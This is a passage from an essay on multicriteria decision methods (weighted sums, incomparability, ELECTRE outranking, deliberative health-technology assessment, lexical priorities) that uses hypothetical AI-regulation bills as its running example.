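Chang accepts all three claims but thinks L and D could still be comparable, because there is a fourth possibility, that they are *on a par*. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they weren't equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one, Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks one small change in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, we can work back up the series one sculptor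 at a time and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

The same reasoning would apply to L and a series of increasingly secretive versions of D. But it closely resembles the paradox that if losing one hair never makes a man bald, then a man with no hair isn't bald. Chang recognises the resemblance and argues that her cases are different, though other philosophers have objected to the argument.

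John Broome thinks vagueness is the real explanation. "Better than" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does. Piggins and Salles (2007) quote his example of a series of churches. He thinks St Peter's in Rome is more impressive than Stonehenge, and Stonehenge is more impressive than the gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey. The comparison with Stonehenge is indeterminate for some churches in between, such as Salisbury Cathedral. If L and D are like that, it is neither true nor false that L is better, and a week's improvement isn't enough to move L out of the borderline zone.

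This explanation requires few new assumptions, since everyone already accepts that words can be vague. Broome also makes the stronger claim that vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several published counterexamples to that principle.

These explanations have different practical consequences. If one bill is better and the legislator doesn't know which, more research or reflection might reveal it. If "better" is vague, research won't settle the matter, though she could decide to use the word more precisely. If the bills are incomparable or on a par, there is no ranking to discover, and she has to choose without one.

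### Choosing when nothing is best

Sen argues that a person can choose reasonably without a full ranking. He calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other option is better than it. If the person can rank every pair consistently, the maximal options are also optimal. Otherwise, there may be several maximal options and no optimal one.

Sen's main example is a man named Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Sen thinks Ashraf could reason as well as anyone can and still not rank the two. But Ashraf would know that either was better than the destruction of all of Iraq, so he could sensibly accept either and reject the third outcome.

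The same holds if a ranking exists but nobody has found it yet. Buridan's ass starved because it couldn't work out which of two haystacks was better. It should have eaten either one. Advising a legislator to wait for more evidence is the same mistake if she has to vote this week.

The matrix shows how a partial ranking can still be useful. Suppose that a point of openness is worth 4 points of risk reduction, as before. This time, though, the legislator will say only that a month of delay is worth somewhere between 5 and 7 points. She calls one option better than another only if it comes out ahead at every rate in that range. It is enough to check the two ends:

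| Value of a month | C against D | L against C | L against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | C ahead by 3 | L ahead by 2 | L ahead by 5 |
| 7 points | C ahead by 1 | C ahead by 6 | D ahead by 5 |

The certification scheme (C) is better than D at every rate, but L's rank depends on the rate. L and C are therefore maximal, D is not, and no option is optimal. The legislator can drop D without deciding exactly what a month is worth.

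The small-improvement argument also applies here. Let L+ be L with a week less delay. L+ is better than L at every rate, but it still scores lower than D when a month is worth 7 points, so L+ and D stay unranked. Cutting a whole month from L's delay would put it ahead of D throughout the range.

Not everyone agrees that a maximal option is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chang's view that a choice needs support from some positive relation between the options, such as being better or on a par. If L and C were truly incomparable, reason couldn't justify choosing either one on her view, while Sen and Raz would allow either choice. This is partly why it matters to Chang that hard choices usually involve parity.

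Choices made in sequence create another problem. Suppose a legislature passes D and later replaces it with a slightly weaker version of L, because it can't rank the two. It then replaces the weaker L with a version of D whose openness score has dropped from 8 to 7, because it can't rank those two either. Each step looks permissible, but the legislature ends up with a worse version of the law it started with.

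Broome answers that someone who gives up one option for another also turns down every worse version of the option she gave up. She should stick to that decision unless she is willing to repudiate it. For a legislature, this could mean keeping a record of the options it gave up and refusing anything worse than one of them.

### Do everyday choices reveal exchange rates?

A common reply is that people trade such values every day. They take dangerous jobs for better pay, or move away from their parents for a career. A city that builds a clinic instead of a park has traded recreation for health.

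This shows that people can choose without a common unit, often easily. It also rules out the most extreme claims about incomparability. Chang observes that such claims usually fail when someone compares a very poor example of one kind of thing with an excellent example of another. If a bill reduced risk by one point and hid everything from the public, almost anyone would prefer a bill that gave up that point and published nearly everything. The second view is plausible only if it ranks many pairs and limits incomparability to less lopsided ones.

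But everyday choices don't show that people have an exchange rate in mind. Someone who becomes a lawyer has shown that she didn't think the law was the worse career. She may have thought it better, or she may have found the two impossible to rank and picked one. In the same way, a legislator who votes for L this year and for something like D next year may not have contradicted herself, because both could have been maximal. This is a real weakness in the argument that every choice reveals a trade-off. (It is also a convenient excuse for a legislator who changed her vote because of a lobbyist.)

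Some people refuse to make certain trades at all. Raz imagines someone who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks refusing such trades is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He doesn't think companionship is worth more than money, since that would mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason. Chang objects that this seems to make incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

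Martinez-Alier and colleagues mention a case from Colombia, where the Uwa people declared their land sacred to keep foreign companies from exploring it for oil. If an analyst asked the Uwa for an exchange rate between their land and money, they would probably not give one. Few people feel that way about a month's delay in releasing an AI model, so the objection to putting a price on delay is weaker than the objection to putting one on sacred land.

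### Outranking, step by step

In the late 1960s Bernard Roy developed a practical method for comparing options without forcing a full ranking. Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* traces it to difficulties with applying value functions to practical problems. Roy's family of methods is called ELECTRE, a French acronym for "elimination and choice expressing reality".

An option *outranks* another if it is at least as good on enough of the criteria and not too much worse on any of the others. An example in Roy (1991), *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods*, shows why he didn't just add up the scores. Two options are scored from 0 to 100 on five criteria. One scores between 46 and 55 on all of them, and the other scores 90 on three and 10 on two. With equal weights, the second option has the higher total, 290 to 258. But Roy thinks that, without further information, we shouldn't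 accept that either is at least as good as the other.

Roy's idea of incomparability is also more modest than Raz's. For him, two options are incomparable when the analyst hesitates between opposite preferences. The analyst might hesitate because the decision-maker has conflicting beliefs, because it is unclear who the decision-maker is or what they think, or because the scores are imprecise. An analyst can therefore use the method without first deciding whether Raz, Chang or Broome is right.

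ELECTRE I, the oldest and simplest version, has three steps:

1. For each pair of options, in both directions, the analyst adds up the weights of the criteria on which the first option is at least as good as the second. Dividing by the sum of all the weights gives the *concordance index*, which must reach a chosen threshold.
2. She checks for vetoes. A *veto threshold* is a gap on one criterion so large that it blocks outranking whatever the other criteria say.
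3. She finds the *kernel*, a set of options that don't outrank one another but that, between them, outrank every option outside the set. She keeps these and drops the rest.

Suppose the weights are again 0.5 for risk reduction, 0.3 for delay and 0.2 for openness, the concordance threshold is 0.6, and a delay gap of more than five months triggers a veto. Voluntary access (V) now joins the other three options. Each cell in the table gives the concordance index for the claim that the row option is at least as good as the column option.

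| | L | C | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 (vetoed) |
| C | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.7 |
| V | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |

L beats C on risk reduction, which has a weight of 0.5, and C beats L on delay and openness, whose weights also total 0.5. The same split occurs between L and D and between C and D. None of these indices reaches 0.6, so none of the three options outranks another.

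L, C and D all beat V on risk reduction and openness, which gives each an index of 0.7 against V. That is enough for C and D to outrank V, but the veto stops L from doing so because L takes six months longer than V. The kernel is therefore L, C and D, and the analyst drops V, which a dominance check could not have eliminated.

The veto doesn't change the kernel here, since C and D already outrank V. But if L and V were the only options, the kernel would contain both with the veto and only L without it.

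The weights are the same numbers as before but have a different meaning. In the weighted sum, 0.3 for delay was part of an exchange rate between months and risk points. Here, Bouyssou says, a weight is more like the number of votes a criterion has, and the concordance threshold is like the majority needed to pass a motion. Adding V meant setting the swing weights again, but votes don't depend on the range of the scores, so the legislator doesn't need to change them here.

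The concordance index also needs only ordinal scores, which is an advantage for a criterion as hard to measure as openness. If C's openness score were 7 instead of 5, C's weighted total would change but the index wouldn't.

But it also means the index ignores the size of a difference. Suppose the agency cut its delay from six months to three. At the old exchange rates, L's total would rise from 0.50 to 0.68, well ahead of C and D. In ELECTRE I, L would still be slower than the other three, so every index would stay the same. The veto against V would disappear, but the kernel would still be L, C and D. By the small-improvement argument, a week needn't settle the choice between two bills, but it is much harder to believe that three months should make no difference.

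Comparing options in pairs also brings in the problems of voting. One option can outrank a second, and the second a third, without the first outranking the third. Outranking can even go round in a circle, as majority votes sometimes do, and ELECTRE I has to remove any circles before it can find the kernel. (Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting is relevant here, and so is rank reversal.)

### From pairs of options to public decisions

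PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans and others developed in the 1980s, takes some account of the size of a difference. *Guide to Multicriteria Evaluation for Environmental Justice Organisations* (Gerber, Rodríguez-Labajos and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a widely used method that gives each criterion a weight and a preference function. This function turns the gap between two options into a degree of preference. An analyst might ignore any difference in delay of up to one month, give full preference to a gap of five months or more, and scale the preference evenly in between. C's delay is four months shorter than L's, so C would get three-quarters of the weight for delay. The method then combines the comparisons and ranks the options. Roy says such models were inspired by outranking and leave room for incomparability, but he doesn't count them as outranking methods in the strict sense.

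Giuseppe Munda, who co-wrote the 1998 paper on weak comparability, has tried to bring the public into the process through an approach he calls social multi-criteria evaluation. Researchers first study the institutions and groups involved in a dispute and use interviews and meetings to work out the options and criteria. Then they fill in a performance matrix, specify how strongly differences on each criterion count, and in some versions set weights. Finally, they rank the options and identify which groups might form coalitions for or against each one. The ranking may be partial, for instance if one option is much better socially and another environmentally.

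Gerber and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Moral and colleagues on water supply for Spain's Costa del Sol. The researchers interviewed people involved, sent questionnaires, observed open meetings and used an opinion poll to score how acceptable each policy was to the public. They compared eight policies on eleven social, economic and environmental criteria. Policies that managed demand for water came out best.

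The researchers presented the results to a focus group of the participants, some of whom suggested new policies. The researchers assessed these on the same criteria and then reviewed the ranking. They considered the study a success because it had clarified the conflicts and helped the participants learn from one another. That is their own judgement, and it doesn't show whether the region ended up with a better water policy.

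The study used NAIADE, a computer program that Munda designed to compare options in pairs. It gives every criterion the same weight, because Munda thought it would be very difficult to get weights from the people involved or any other source. Even with equal weights, the influence of each concern depends on how the criteria are divided. If the researchers had split one environmental criterion into two, the environment would have counted for more. Gerber and colleagues warn that the program's preference thresholds are hard to set, and that participants may not accept the result of a calculation they can't follow.

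### Arbitrary thresholds and missing winners

The thresholds in ELECTRE I face the same objection, since the choice of 0.6 and five months needs justifying. Bouyssou replies that there is usually no "true" value to find, especially when the decision-maker is as remote as the state. He suggests starting from judgements the people involved hold and checking which results stay the same under other reasonable values.

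This works fairly well for the concordance threshold. Any value above 0.5 and up to 0.7 gives the same kernel, because the same combinations of criteria win throughout that range. With these weights, an option outranks another if it is at least as good on risk reduction and on at least one other criterion, unless there is a veto. A legislator can discuss that rule without numbers, for example by asking why shorter delay and greater openness together shouldn't be enough.

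At exactly 0.5, however, L and C would outrank each other, and so would C and D. In Roy's terms, each pair would change from incomparable to indifferent, although the proposals themselves had not changed.

The analyst can set the veto threshold with a thought experiment. She describes an agency that is better than voluntary access on risk reduction and openness but slower, and asks the legislator how much extra delay would make the agency no longer at least as good as voluntary access. The answer is at least a real judgement about policy, but it may be quite rough, and the result can depend on it.

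For example, suppose the weight on risk reduction rises to 0.6, and delay and openness share the remaining 0.4. L now outranks C, and C outranks D. Whether L also outranks D depends on how the veto treats a gap equal to the five-month threshold, because L's delay is exactly five months longer than D's. Bouyssou defines a gap as large only if it exceeds the threshold, but his formula also blocks a gap that equals it. If a five-month gap is allowed, L outranks C and D, and the kernel is L and V. V stays in because C and D are out and the veto still stops L from outranking it. If a five-month gap is blocked, the kernel is L and D. D stays in because only C outranks it and C is out, and V drops out because D outranks it.

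So the thresholds involve value judgements, just as exchange rates do. With ELECTRE I, the legislator makes cruder judgements, which may be easier to make and defend, but a small change in one can suddenly change the answer. An analyst who reports a kernel should also say which nearby thresholds would give a different kernel.

The other complaint is that the legislator asked which bill to support and got three names. Ruling out V may not have helped her, since she may never have intended to vote for it. To a decision analyst, the method seems to stop just before the hard part, because whoever picks one of the three still has to trade risk against delay and openness, and may never explain how.

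The method's defenders can argue that a winner isn't much help if it depends on weights nobody can justify. In the weighted sum, C won by 0.02, and a different curve for delay moved it to last place. The analyst would have misled the legislator by telling her only that C came first. The partial result shows that her judgements so far leave the choice between L, C and D open, so nobody can claim that the analysis has settled the matter.

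Even so, three surviving options may be more than necessary. When the legislator gave a range for the value of a month, she could eliminate D, which ELECTRE I kept. That took more information, including an exact value for openness and the assumption that equal differences in its score matter equally. She has good reason to eliminate D only if she believes those things, and in that case ELECTRE I leaves out information she has.

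## Third view: use the criteria to structure deliberation

After ELECTRE I, the legislator still has to choose among three options. People who hold the third view think she should do this by debating the matrix with others, in public if possible, and then giving her reasons. They use many of the decision analyst's tools, including tables of scores and sometimes weights, but they don't choose by total score.

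Their main argument is that a public decision doesn't belong to a single person whose weights an analyst could measure. Keeney could question the nurse who ordered the blood because the decision was hers. A law on frontier AI affects developers, patients waiting for new treatments, and everyone a catastrophe might harm, and these groups would weight the criteria differently.

If an analyst averages the answers, the proposal that comes out first may be one that no group ranks first. Suppose one group thinks a month of delay is as bad as losing 4 points of risk reduction, and a second group of the same size thinks it is as bad as losing 10. A point of openness is still worth 4. The first group ranks the licensing agency (L) first, then the certification scheme (C), then the disclosure law (D). The second group ranks them in the opposite order. At the average of 7 points a month, C comes first.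 C may be a sensible compromise, but whether to compromise is a political question, and an analyst who averages the answers decides it without anyone having to defend the decision.

People may also have no settled views for a survey to measure. Few voters have considered how many months of delay they would accept for a one-point gain in openness. *Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for Health Benefit Package Design* (Oortwijn, Jansen and Baltussen, 2021) treats deliberation partly as a way for people to learn what their values mean and how much they matter. A survey taken before discussion would not capture what they learn.

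Reasons also matter to the people who lose out from a decision. A patient who has to wait six months for a useful system learns nothing from hearing that delay had a weight of 0.3. If the agency tells her that it needs six months because its last round of tests took five, she can at least dispute that. Richardson, Mittmann and Kaunelis, who write about health policy, think everyone involved is unlikely to agree on a decision when different values are at stake, so it is important that they accept the process.

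### Multicriteria mapping

Multicriteria mapping came out of the dispute over genetically modified (GM) food. According to the STEPS Centre's *Multicriteria Mapping*, researchers first developed it in 1997 for a collaboration between industry, government, academics and non-governmental organisations. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex and Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK, a group that monitors genetic technologies, used it to study a GM crop in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (2001). They argued that regulators' procedures for assessing such crops neglected many possible kinds of impact.

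European regulators already had a system that was meant to be precautionary, but its decisions had not won public confidence. *Finding a precautionary approach to technological developments* (2002) recommends "mapping" the alternative views instead of prescribing a single solution. In *GM crops* (2004), subtitled "Those who choose the questions determine the answers", Mayer and Stirling objected to letting only experts decide which questions to ask and which comparisons to make. If a regulator asks only whether a GM crop is riskier than the conventional variety, for instance, it never considers organic farming. Asking only whether a licensing agency would be better than voluntary access would similarly leave out C and D.

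Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, describe the current version. A researcher usually interviews one person at a time, for two or three hours, and takes them through five steps:

1. *Options.* Every participant assesses the same core options, so that the researchers can compare the results. She can also add options of her own.
2. *Criteria.* She defines her own criteria, perhaps three or four at first. (With more than about twelve, the scoring becomes exhausting.) She can also declare a *principle*, which rules out an option however well it does otherwise.
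3. *Scores.* She gives each option two scores on each criterion, one pessimistic and one optimistic. The interviewer writes down what would have to be true for each.
4. *Weights.* She weights the criteria, taking into account how far apart the best and worst options are on each, much as with swing weights.
5. *Ranks.* The software adds up the weighted scores and shows a range for each option. If the result surprises her, she can go back and change her weights. She can change her scores too, if she has a concrete reason, which the interviewer records.

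Within each interview, the ranking comes from a weighted sum, as in the first view. But the researchers then compare the participants' rankings, group them by perspective, and look for the assumptions that explain why they differ. The software can combine scores across groups, but Coburn and colleagues warn against using the method just to produce one final view. They consider the participants' reasons at least as important as the numbers.

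The method scales up fairly well. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* describes a project on obesity, run from 2003 to 2006, in which 27 researchers in nine countries interviewed more than 180 people. Everyone interviewed assessed the same twelve policies, from food labelling to reform of the European Union's farm subsidies, along with any variants they wanted to add.

A decision analyst will be uneasy about the last step, because a participant who can keep adjusting her weights until her favourite option wins can never learn from the calculation that she was wrong. Coburn and colleagues knowingly allow this. An interviewer who suspects a participant of gaming the result should only ask for her reasons and record them, because the method isn't meant to teach people what to think. That makes sense if the purpose is to find out what people think, but it makes a ranking from one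 of these interviews weak evidence that the person's preferences are consistent.

### Two interviews about the three bills

Suppose a researcher interviews a biosecurity expert about L, C and D. The expert accepts the earlier exchange rates, with a month worth 6 points of risk reduction and a point of openness worth 4. But she won't give a single score for how well each scheme would work, because that depends on how the government sets it up. The totals below are in points of risk reduction, measured from the earlier imaginary proposal that scored worst on every criterion. Her scores, like the rest of the example, are invented.

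| Option | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case | Range of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | The agency can't hire enough experts: 40 points of risk reduction, 6 months, openness 3 | It hires them: 90 points, 4 months, openness 3 | 10 to 72 |
| C | Companies control the board: 35 points, 3 months, openness 4 | Independent directors control it: 60 points, 2 months, openness 5 | 27 to 62 |
| D | Companies redact most of what matters: 30 points, 1 month, openness 6 | They publish nearly all of it: 35 points, 1 month, openness 8 | 42 to 55 |

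L comes first and D last if everything goes well, and the order is reversed if everything goes badly. Scoring each bill at the midpoint of its range would give L 41, C 44.5 and D 48.5, which makes the bills look quite similar and hides that L is a gamble on hiring.

The legislator could address hiring by writing higher salaries into the bill, or by delaying the licensing power until the agency has enough staff. If she thinks Congress will never pay for the staff, she has a good reason to prefer D, even if she cares a great deal about catastrophic risk. She would still want to know how likely each case is, since the table gives no probabilities.

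The second interview is with a journalist. On principle, he rejects any scheme with an openness score below 4, which rules out L however much it reduces risk. In a weighted sum, L's risk score would have made up for its secrecy. He then adds an option, a licensing agency that must publish the reasons for every decision. He gives it 80 points of risk reduction, six months of delay and an openness score of 7. At the expert's exchange rates it would total 66, well above the 52 that C, the original winner, gets from the matrix scores. Perhaps he is too optimistic about how much such an agency could safely publish, but a survey that asked only for weights on three fixed bills would not have produced his proposal.

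### Accountability for reasonableness

Committees that advise health services can't stop at a map, because they have to say yes or no to a treatment. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a standard for them called *accountability for reasonableness*. They thought that fair-minded people would go on disagreeing about which patients should come first, and that no agreed principle would settle it. So they asked what would make a decision legitimate even to people who disagreed with it, and arrived at four conditions:

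- *Publicity*: the body publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- *Relevance*: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to the choice.
- *Appeal and revision*: people can challenge a decision, and the body can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- *Enforcement*: a law, regulator or other arrangement makes sure that the body meets the first three conditions.

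An AI licensing agency could meet the relevance condition if it refused a licence because the developer's tests were incomplete, but not if it refused one because the developer had annoyed a minister.

Oortwijn and colleagues have turned these ideas into a procedure for health technology assessment (HTA) agencies, which advise governments on which treatments to pay for. They call it an *evidence-informed deliberative process*. The agency first appoints a committee, ideally with ten to fifteen voting members who reflect the range of values in the population. It then chooses criteria, using a workshop and public comment, and selects the treatments to examine.

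For each treatment, the agency defines the question and gathers evidence. The committee then discusses the evidence, often starting from a performance matrix. It should aim for consensus but can vote if it has to. The agency publishes the recommendation with the arguments behind it, hears appeals, and later checks how well the whole process is working.

*Priority Setting for Universal Health Coverage* describes how provincial authorities in West Java, Indonesia, used an earlier version of the approach to plan their response to HIV. They set up a panel of people with different interests, who worked out criteria that they all considered reasonable. Ghana, Iran, Moldova, Pakistan and Ukraine have since used the approach to revise the lists of treatments they cover. Oortwijn and colleagues admit, though, that there is so far only anecdotal evidence that it makes decisions more legitimate.

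### What health agencies do with the matrix

*Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Health Technology Assessment Agencies* (Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three ways a committee can use a performance matrix. In *qualitative* MCDA, the committee discusses the matrix and makes an overall judgement. In *quantitative* MCDA, it calculates a weighted total for each treatment and then discusses the ranking. In *MCDA with decision rules*, simple rules guide the main trade-off and the committee deliberates about the rest.

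The review covered 36 studies from 1990 to 2018, of which 35 were quantitative, partly because the search included only self-described MCDA studies. Only ten of the 35 reported any discussion of the results, and the discussion changed the ranking in just three of those. The committees may have agreed with the totals or simply deferred to them.

Some of the totals deserved less deference. In a South Korean study of cancer drugs, clinical benefit had a weight of 22 per cent, so a drug that did nothing for patients could in principle score 78 out of 100. Any doctor on a committee would notice this problem. The weighted sum doesn't account for it because it assumes preferential independence, which means that preferences on some criteria don't depend on how the drug scores on the others. But a low price or a convenient dose has no value if the drug doesn't work.

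Another problem is that 29 of the 36 studies included cost as a criterion, so people had to weight it against the benefits. Money spent on one treatment isn't available for other patients, and Baltussen and colleagues doubt that the people setting the weights knew what else the budget could buy.

Decision rules can deal with this by setting a price for health. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equivalent to one year in full health. If a new drug costs £9,000 more than existing treatment and adds 0.3 QALYs, it costs £30,000 per QALY. Under rules published in 2015, the Dutch agency would initially favour a treatment for a mild condition if it cost less than €20,000 per QALY. The limit was €50,000 for severe conditions and €80,000 for very severe ones. The committee then considered whether anything else should change the recommendation.

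In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has also combined a cost threshold with judgement. Under its 2013 guide, once a treatment cost more than £20,000 per QALY, the committee had to consider how certain the estimate was, how innovative the treatment was, whether it extended life for dying patients, and whether it served aims of the health service other than health. NICE later allowed £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY in a separate programme for very rare diseases. It has since revised its methods, so these figures may not be its current limits. At a workshop NICE held in 2012, the great majority of the experts advised against putting weights on the additional criteria, because they wanted the committee to stay flexible.

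A legislature could treat the AI bills similarly. It might adopt a rule that each extra month of delay must bring at least 6 more points of risk reduction. Moving from D to C brings 20 points for one month of delay, and moving from C to L brings another 30 for four more months, or 7.5 a month, so L gets the initial recommendation. The committee then has to debate whether L's secrecy is bad enough to overturn that recommendation, and explain its decision.

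Established agencies use scoring less often than the research literature would suggest. Oortwijn and colleagues found that none of the eight agencies they examined used weighted scores as of March 2021. Those in Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and Thailand used qualitative judgement, while NICE and its counterparts in Scotland and Australia used decision rules. Baltussen and colleagues say that some agencies elsewhere have used weighted scores. Researchers still keep producing new scoring systems. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in Health Technology Assessment*, by Agorastos, Pavi and colleagues, reports 47 frameworks that had been developed or piloted, based on a search in January 2026.

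Agencies might avoid weights because deliberation works better, or because vague reasons are easier to defend than numbers. But in the countries where Oortwijn and colleagues helped introduce their process, committee members seemed drawn to the quantitative approach.

### Does deliberation hide the weights?

A decision analyst would say that a committee that chooses L over C has still traded some criteria against others without recording how it weighed them, and may have chosen L only because one member was more forceful than the rest. Baltussen and colleagues accept that dominant members can sway a discussion and that people struggle to keep many criteria in mind at once. *Health Benefit Package Revision Is an Art as Much as a Science* adds that committees tire when they have many services to evaluate, which can lead to weaker decisions.

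Unstated considerations seem to matter in practice. *The RELIANT checklist* points out that similar European health systems have made different recommendations about the same treatments. It suggests that political, social or ethical factors may have influenced these recommendations, sometimes without committee members realising it. The countries may instead have reasonably different priorities, but if they don't publish their reasons, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. *Can MCDA Informed AI Improve Consistency in HTA Decisions* (2026) argues that committees can become inconsistent because they don't give transparent weights to the additional factors they consider.

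Supporters of deliberation reply that published reasons serve the same purpose as published weights. A committee can cite its earlier arguments, much as a court cites precedent, and critics can complain when it ignores those arguments.

That only works if the reasons are available, and often they aren't. *The global landscape of country-level health technology assessment processes* (Mirelman, Goel and Tan-Torres Edejer, 2025) reports a World Health Organization survey from 2020 and 2021 of 104 countries with a formal national process. Only 27 said they published the rationale for their decisions, and 72 said they didn't. Just 22 said it was possible to appeal, though most of the rest didn't answer that question. So the analyst's complaint is justified for many real committees, which fail even the first of Daniels and Sabin's conditions.

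Published reasons can also be too vague to check. "The risk reduction justifies the delay" could come from a committee that thinks a month is worth 1 point or from one that thinks it is worth 5. But the committee can calculate what its choice implies. Choosing L over C makes sense only if a month is worth no more than 5.5 points, the limit found earlier. After deciding, the members could work out this limit and ask themselves whether they believe it. They would then have something definite to be consistent with next year, without having to agree on an exact weight.

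### When the map leaves the choice open

The other common complaint is that a legislator who has to vote this week doesn't need a map of who disagrees with whom. Coburn and colleagues tell interviewers to explain at the start that the aim is not to find a single best option, and that the results are unlikely to dictate a decision.

A map can still shorten the list of proposals. The two groups from earlier, who valued a month of delay at 4 and 10 points, had different first choices. If the researcher adds voluntary access (V), both groups rank it last, so the legislator can drop it without taking sides. The interviews also produced two possible amendments to the licensing bill, money for staff and a duty to publish reasons. Either might win over some of the bill's opponents.

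After that, someone with authority has to decide. Of the eight health agencies, two rely on consensus, two vote if they need to, and four vote routinely. Legislatures vote too. A vote makes clear who is responsible for the choice, though it doesn't show that the majority weighed the criteria well. Deliberation can also be the last stage of a scoring exercise, as it was for the UK's radioactive waste committee.

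The complaint is strongest when nobody has set a deadline. Anyone who prefers the present arrangements can keep asking for another round of interviews, which is hard to object to, and those arrangements continue in the meantime. In the United States, they are the state disclosure laws and a voluntary accord, so a Congress that keeps deliberating has chosen something close to D in three states and V in the others.

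## Fourth view: set priorities and limits instead of weights

Instead of weighting the criteria, a legislator can decide in advance which one comes first, or what minimum every bill has to meet. People who prefer this approach don't think a bill's speed should make up for its being too dangerous or denying people something they have a right to. The weighted sum is *compensatory*, meaning that a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Priorities and limits restrict or forbid such trades.

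### Catastrophe first or rights first

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, come close to putting the prevention of catastrophe before everything else. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They think the present course will probably end in catastrophe through loss of control, misuse, war between great powers or lasting authoritarian rule. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, and then agree on an international halt. They think every other path they consider carries "unacceptable risk", which suggests that faster access to useful systems couldn't justify that risk.

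Others put basic rights first. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a two-stage rule. The first stage excludes any use of AI that fails minimum rights constraints, and the second compares the remaining uses on several criteria. Trade-offs are allowed only in the second stage. For instance, a hiring system that recommends the same proportion of applicants from every group might still be unjust if rejected applicants can't get errors corrected. *The urban right to AI* (2026) also treats rights as a floor, and would give communities the power to contest, revise and shut down systems that shape their lives.

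A criterion has *strict* or *lexical* priority if no gain on the other criteria, however large, can outweigh a loss on it. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If risk comes first in the example, the licensing agency (L) wins because it scores highest on that criterion, with 80 points, regardless of delay or openness. The matrix has no column for rights, but someone who believes the public has a right to see how companies handle AI might put openness first, and would then pick the disclosure law (D).

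### A trivial gain in safety

Suppose somebody proposes a version of L that reduces risk by 80.1 points instead of 80 but delays releases by five years instead of six months. Under strict priority, the new version ranks higher, even though at the earlier exchange rate of 6 points a month, the extra 54 months would be as bad as losing 324 points. Two bills will almost never have exactly the same risk score, so the other criteria would hardly ever count.

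One reply is that extinction is bad enough to justify a very long wait. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives on average, before counting future generations. This is a serious argument, but it supports giving risk a very high weight rather than strict priority. Few people would wait five years for a cut of one in a trillion, which would save less than a hundredth of a life on average by the same calculation.

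Another reply is to treat small differences in risk as ties, so that when two bills are within 5 points of each other, the faster one wins. But this rule can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three bills reduce risk by 80, 76 and 72 points, with delays of six, three and one months. The 76-point bill beats the 80-point bill because it is faster, and the 72-point bill beats the 76-point bill for the same reason, but the 80-point bill beats the 72-point bill on risk. Fixed bands, such as 70 to 79 and 80 to 89, would prevent this, but then an 80-point bill would beat a 79-point bill however long its delay, while 80-point and 89-point bills would count as tied on risk.

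Strict priority is easier to accept when following it means giving up little. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that an AI system should give strict priority to an instruction to shut down, whatever else it is working on. An aeroplane's crew can switch off the autopilot in the same way, because a qualified pilot is there to take over. Strict priority is harder to accept when a patient is waiting for a treatment that AI might help to find, because the patient has no such backup.

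Giving priority to catastrophic risk also means that the most disputed column of the matrix overrides all the others. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies how automated systems affect society, objects to setting priorities this way. It argues that people start with a speculative claim about superintelligence, come to treat it as given, and then let it constrain every other policy choice.

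Rights-first rules have a different problem, because rights conflict. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that an order of fundamental rights is hard to defend in the abstract. Public health might come before privacy in one use of AI and not in another, so somebody has to balance the two case by case. Ahn's rule avoids part of this difficulty, since each right only has to reach a minimum, but the minimums could still conflict.

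### A minimum standard, then the fastest bill

A limit is less demanding than strict priority. Suppose the legislator requires at least 40 points of risk reduction and then takes the bill with the least delay. D and voluntary access (V) fail the test. The certification scheme (C) and L both pass, and C wins because it is four months faster. (The veto in ELECTRE I limits the gap between two options, whereas here every option faces the same fixed standard.)

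She never has to say how many points a month is worth, but the choice of limit does much the same job:

| Minimum risk reduction | Bill chosen |
|---|---|
| 10 points or less | V |
| More than 10, up to 30 | D |
| More than 30, up to 50 | C |
| More than 50, up to 80 | L |
| More than 80 | None |

Anyone who knows the scores can therefore get the bill they want by picking the right limit. Setting the limit before scoring the bills would make that harder.

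Limits also make results change abruptly at the threshold. If D's sponsors raised its risk reduction from 30 points to 39, they would gain nothing, but one more point would bring D up to the limit and make it the winner. Above the limit, further risk reduction doesn't count, so an amended C with 75 points and one more week of delay would lose to the original C with 50. This is the trivial-gain objection with the criteria swapped, since a week's delay outweighs 25 points of risk reduction.

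Uncertain scores make the cutoff more awkward. On the biosecurity expert's pessimistic scores from the earlier interview, C falls short with 35 points and only L passes. On her optimistic scores, C also passes, and it wins. Anyone who writes a limit into law has to specify which estimate counts.

### Where would the number come from?

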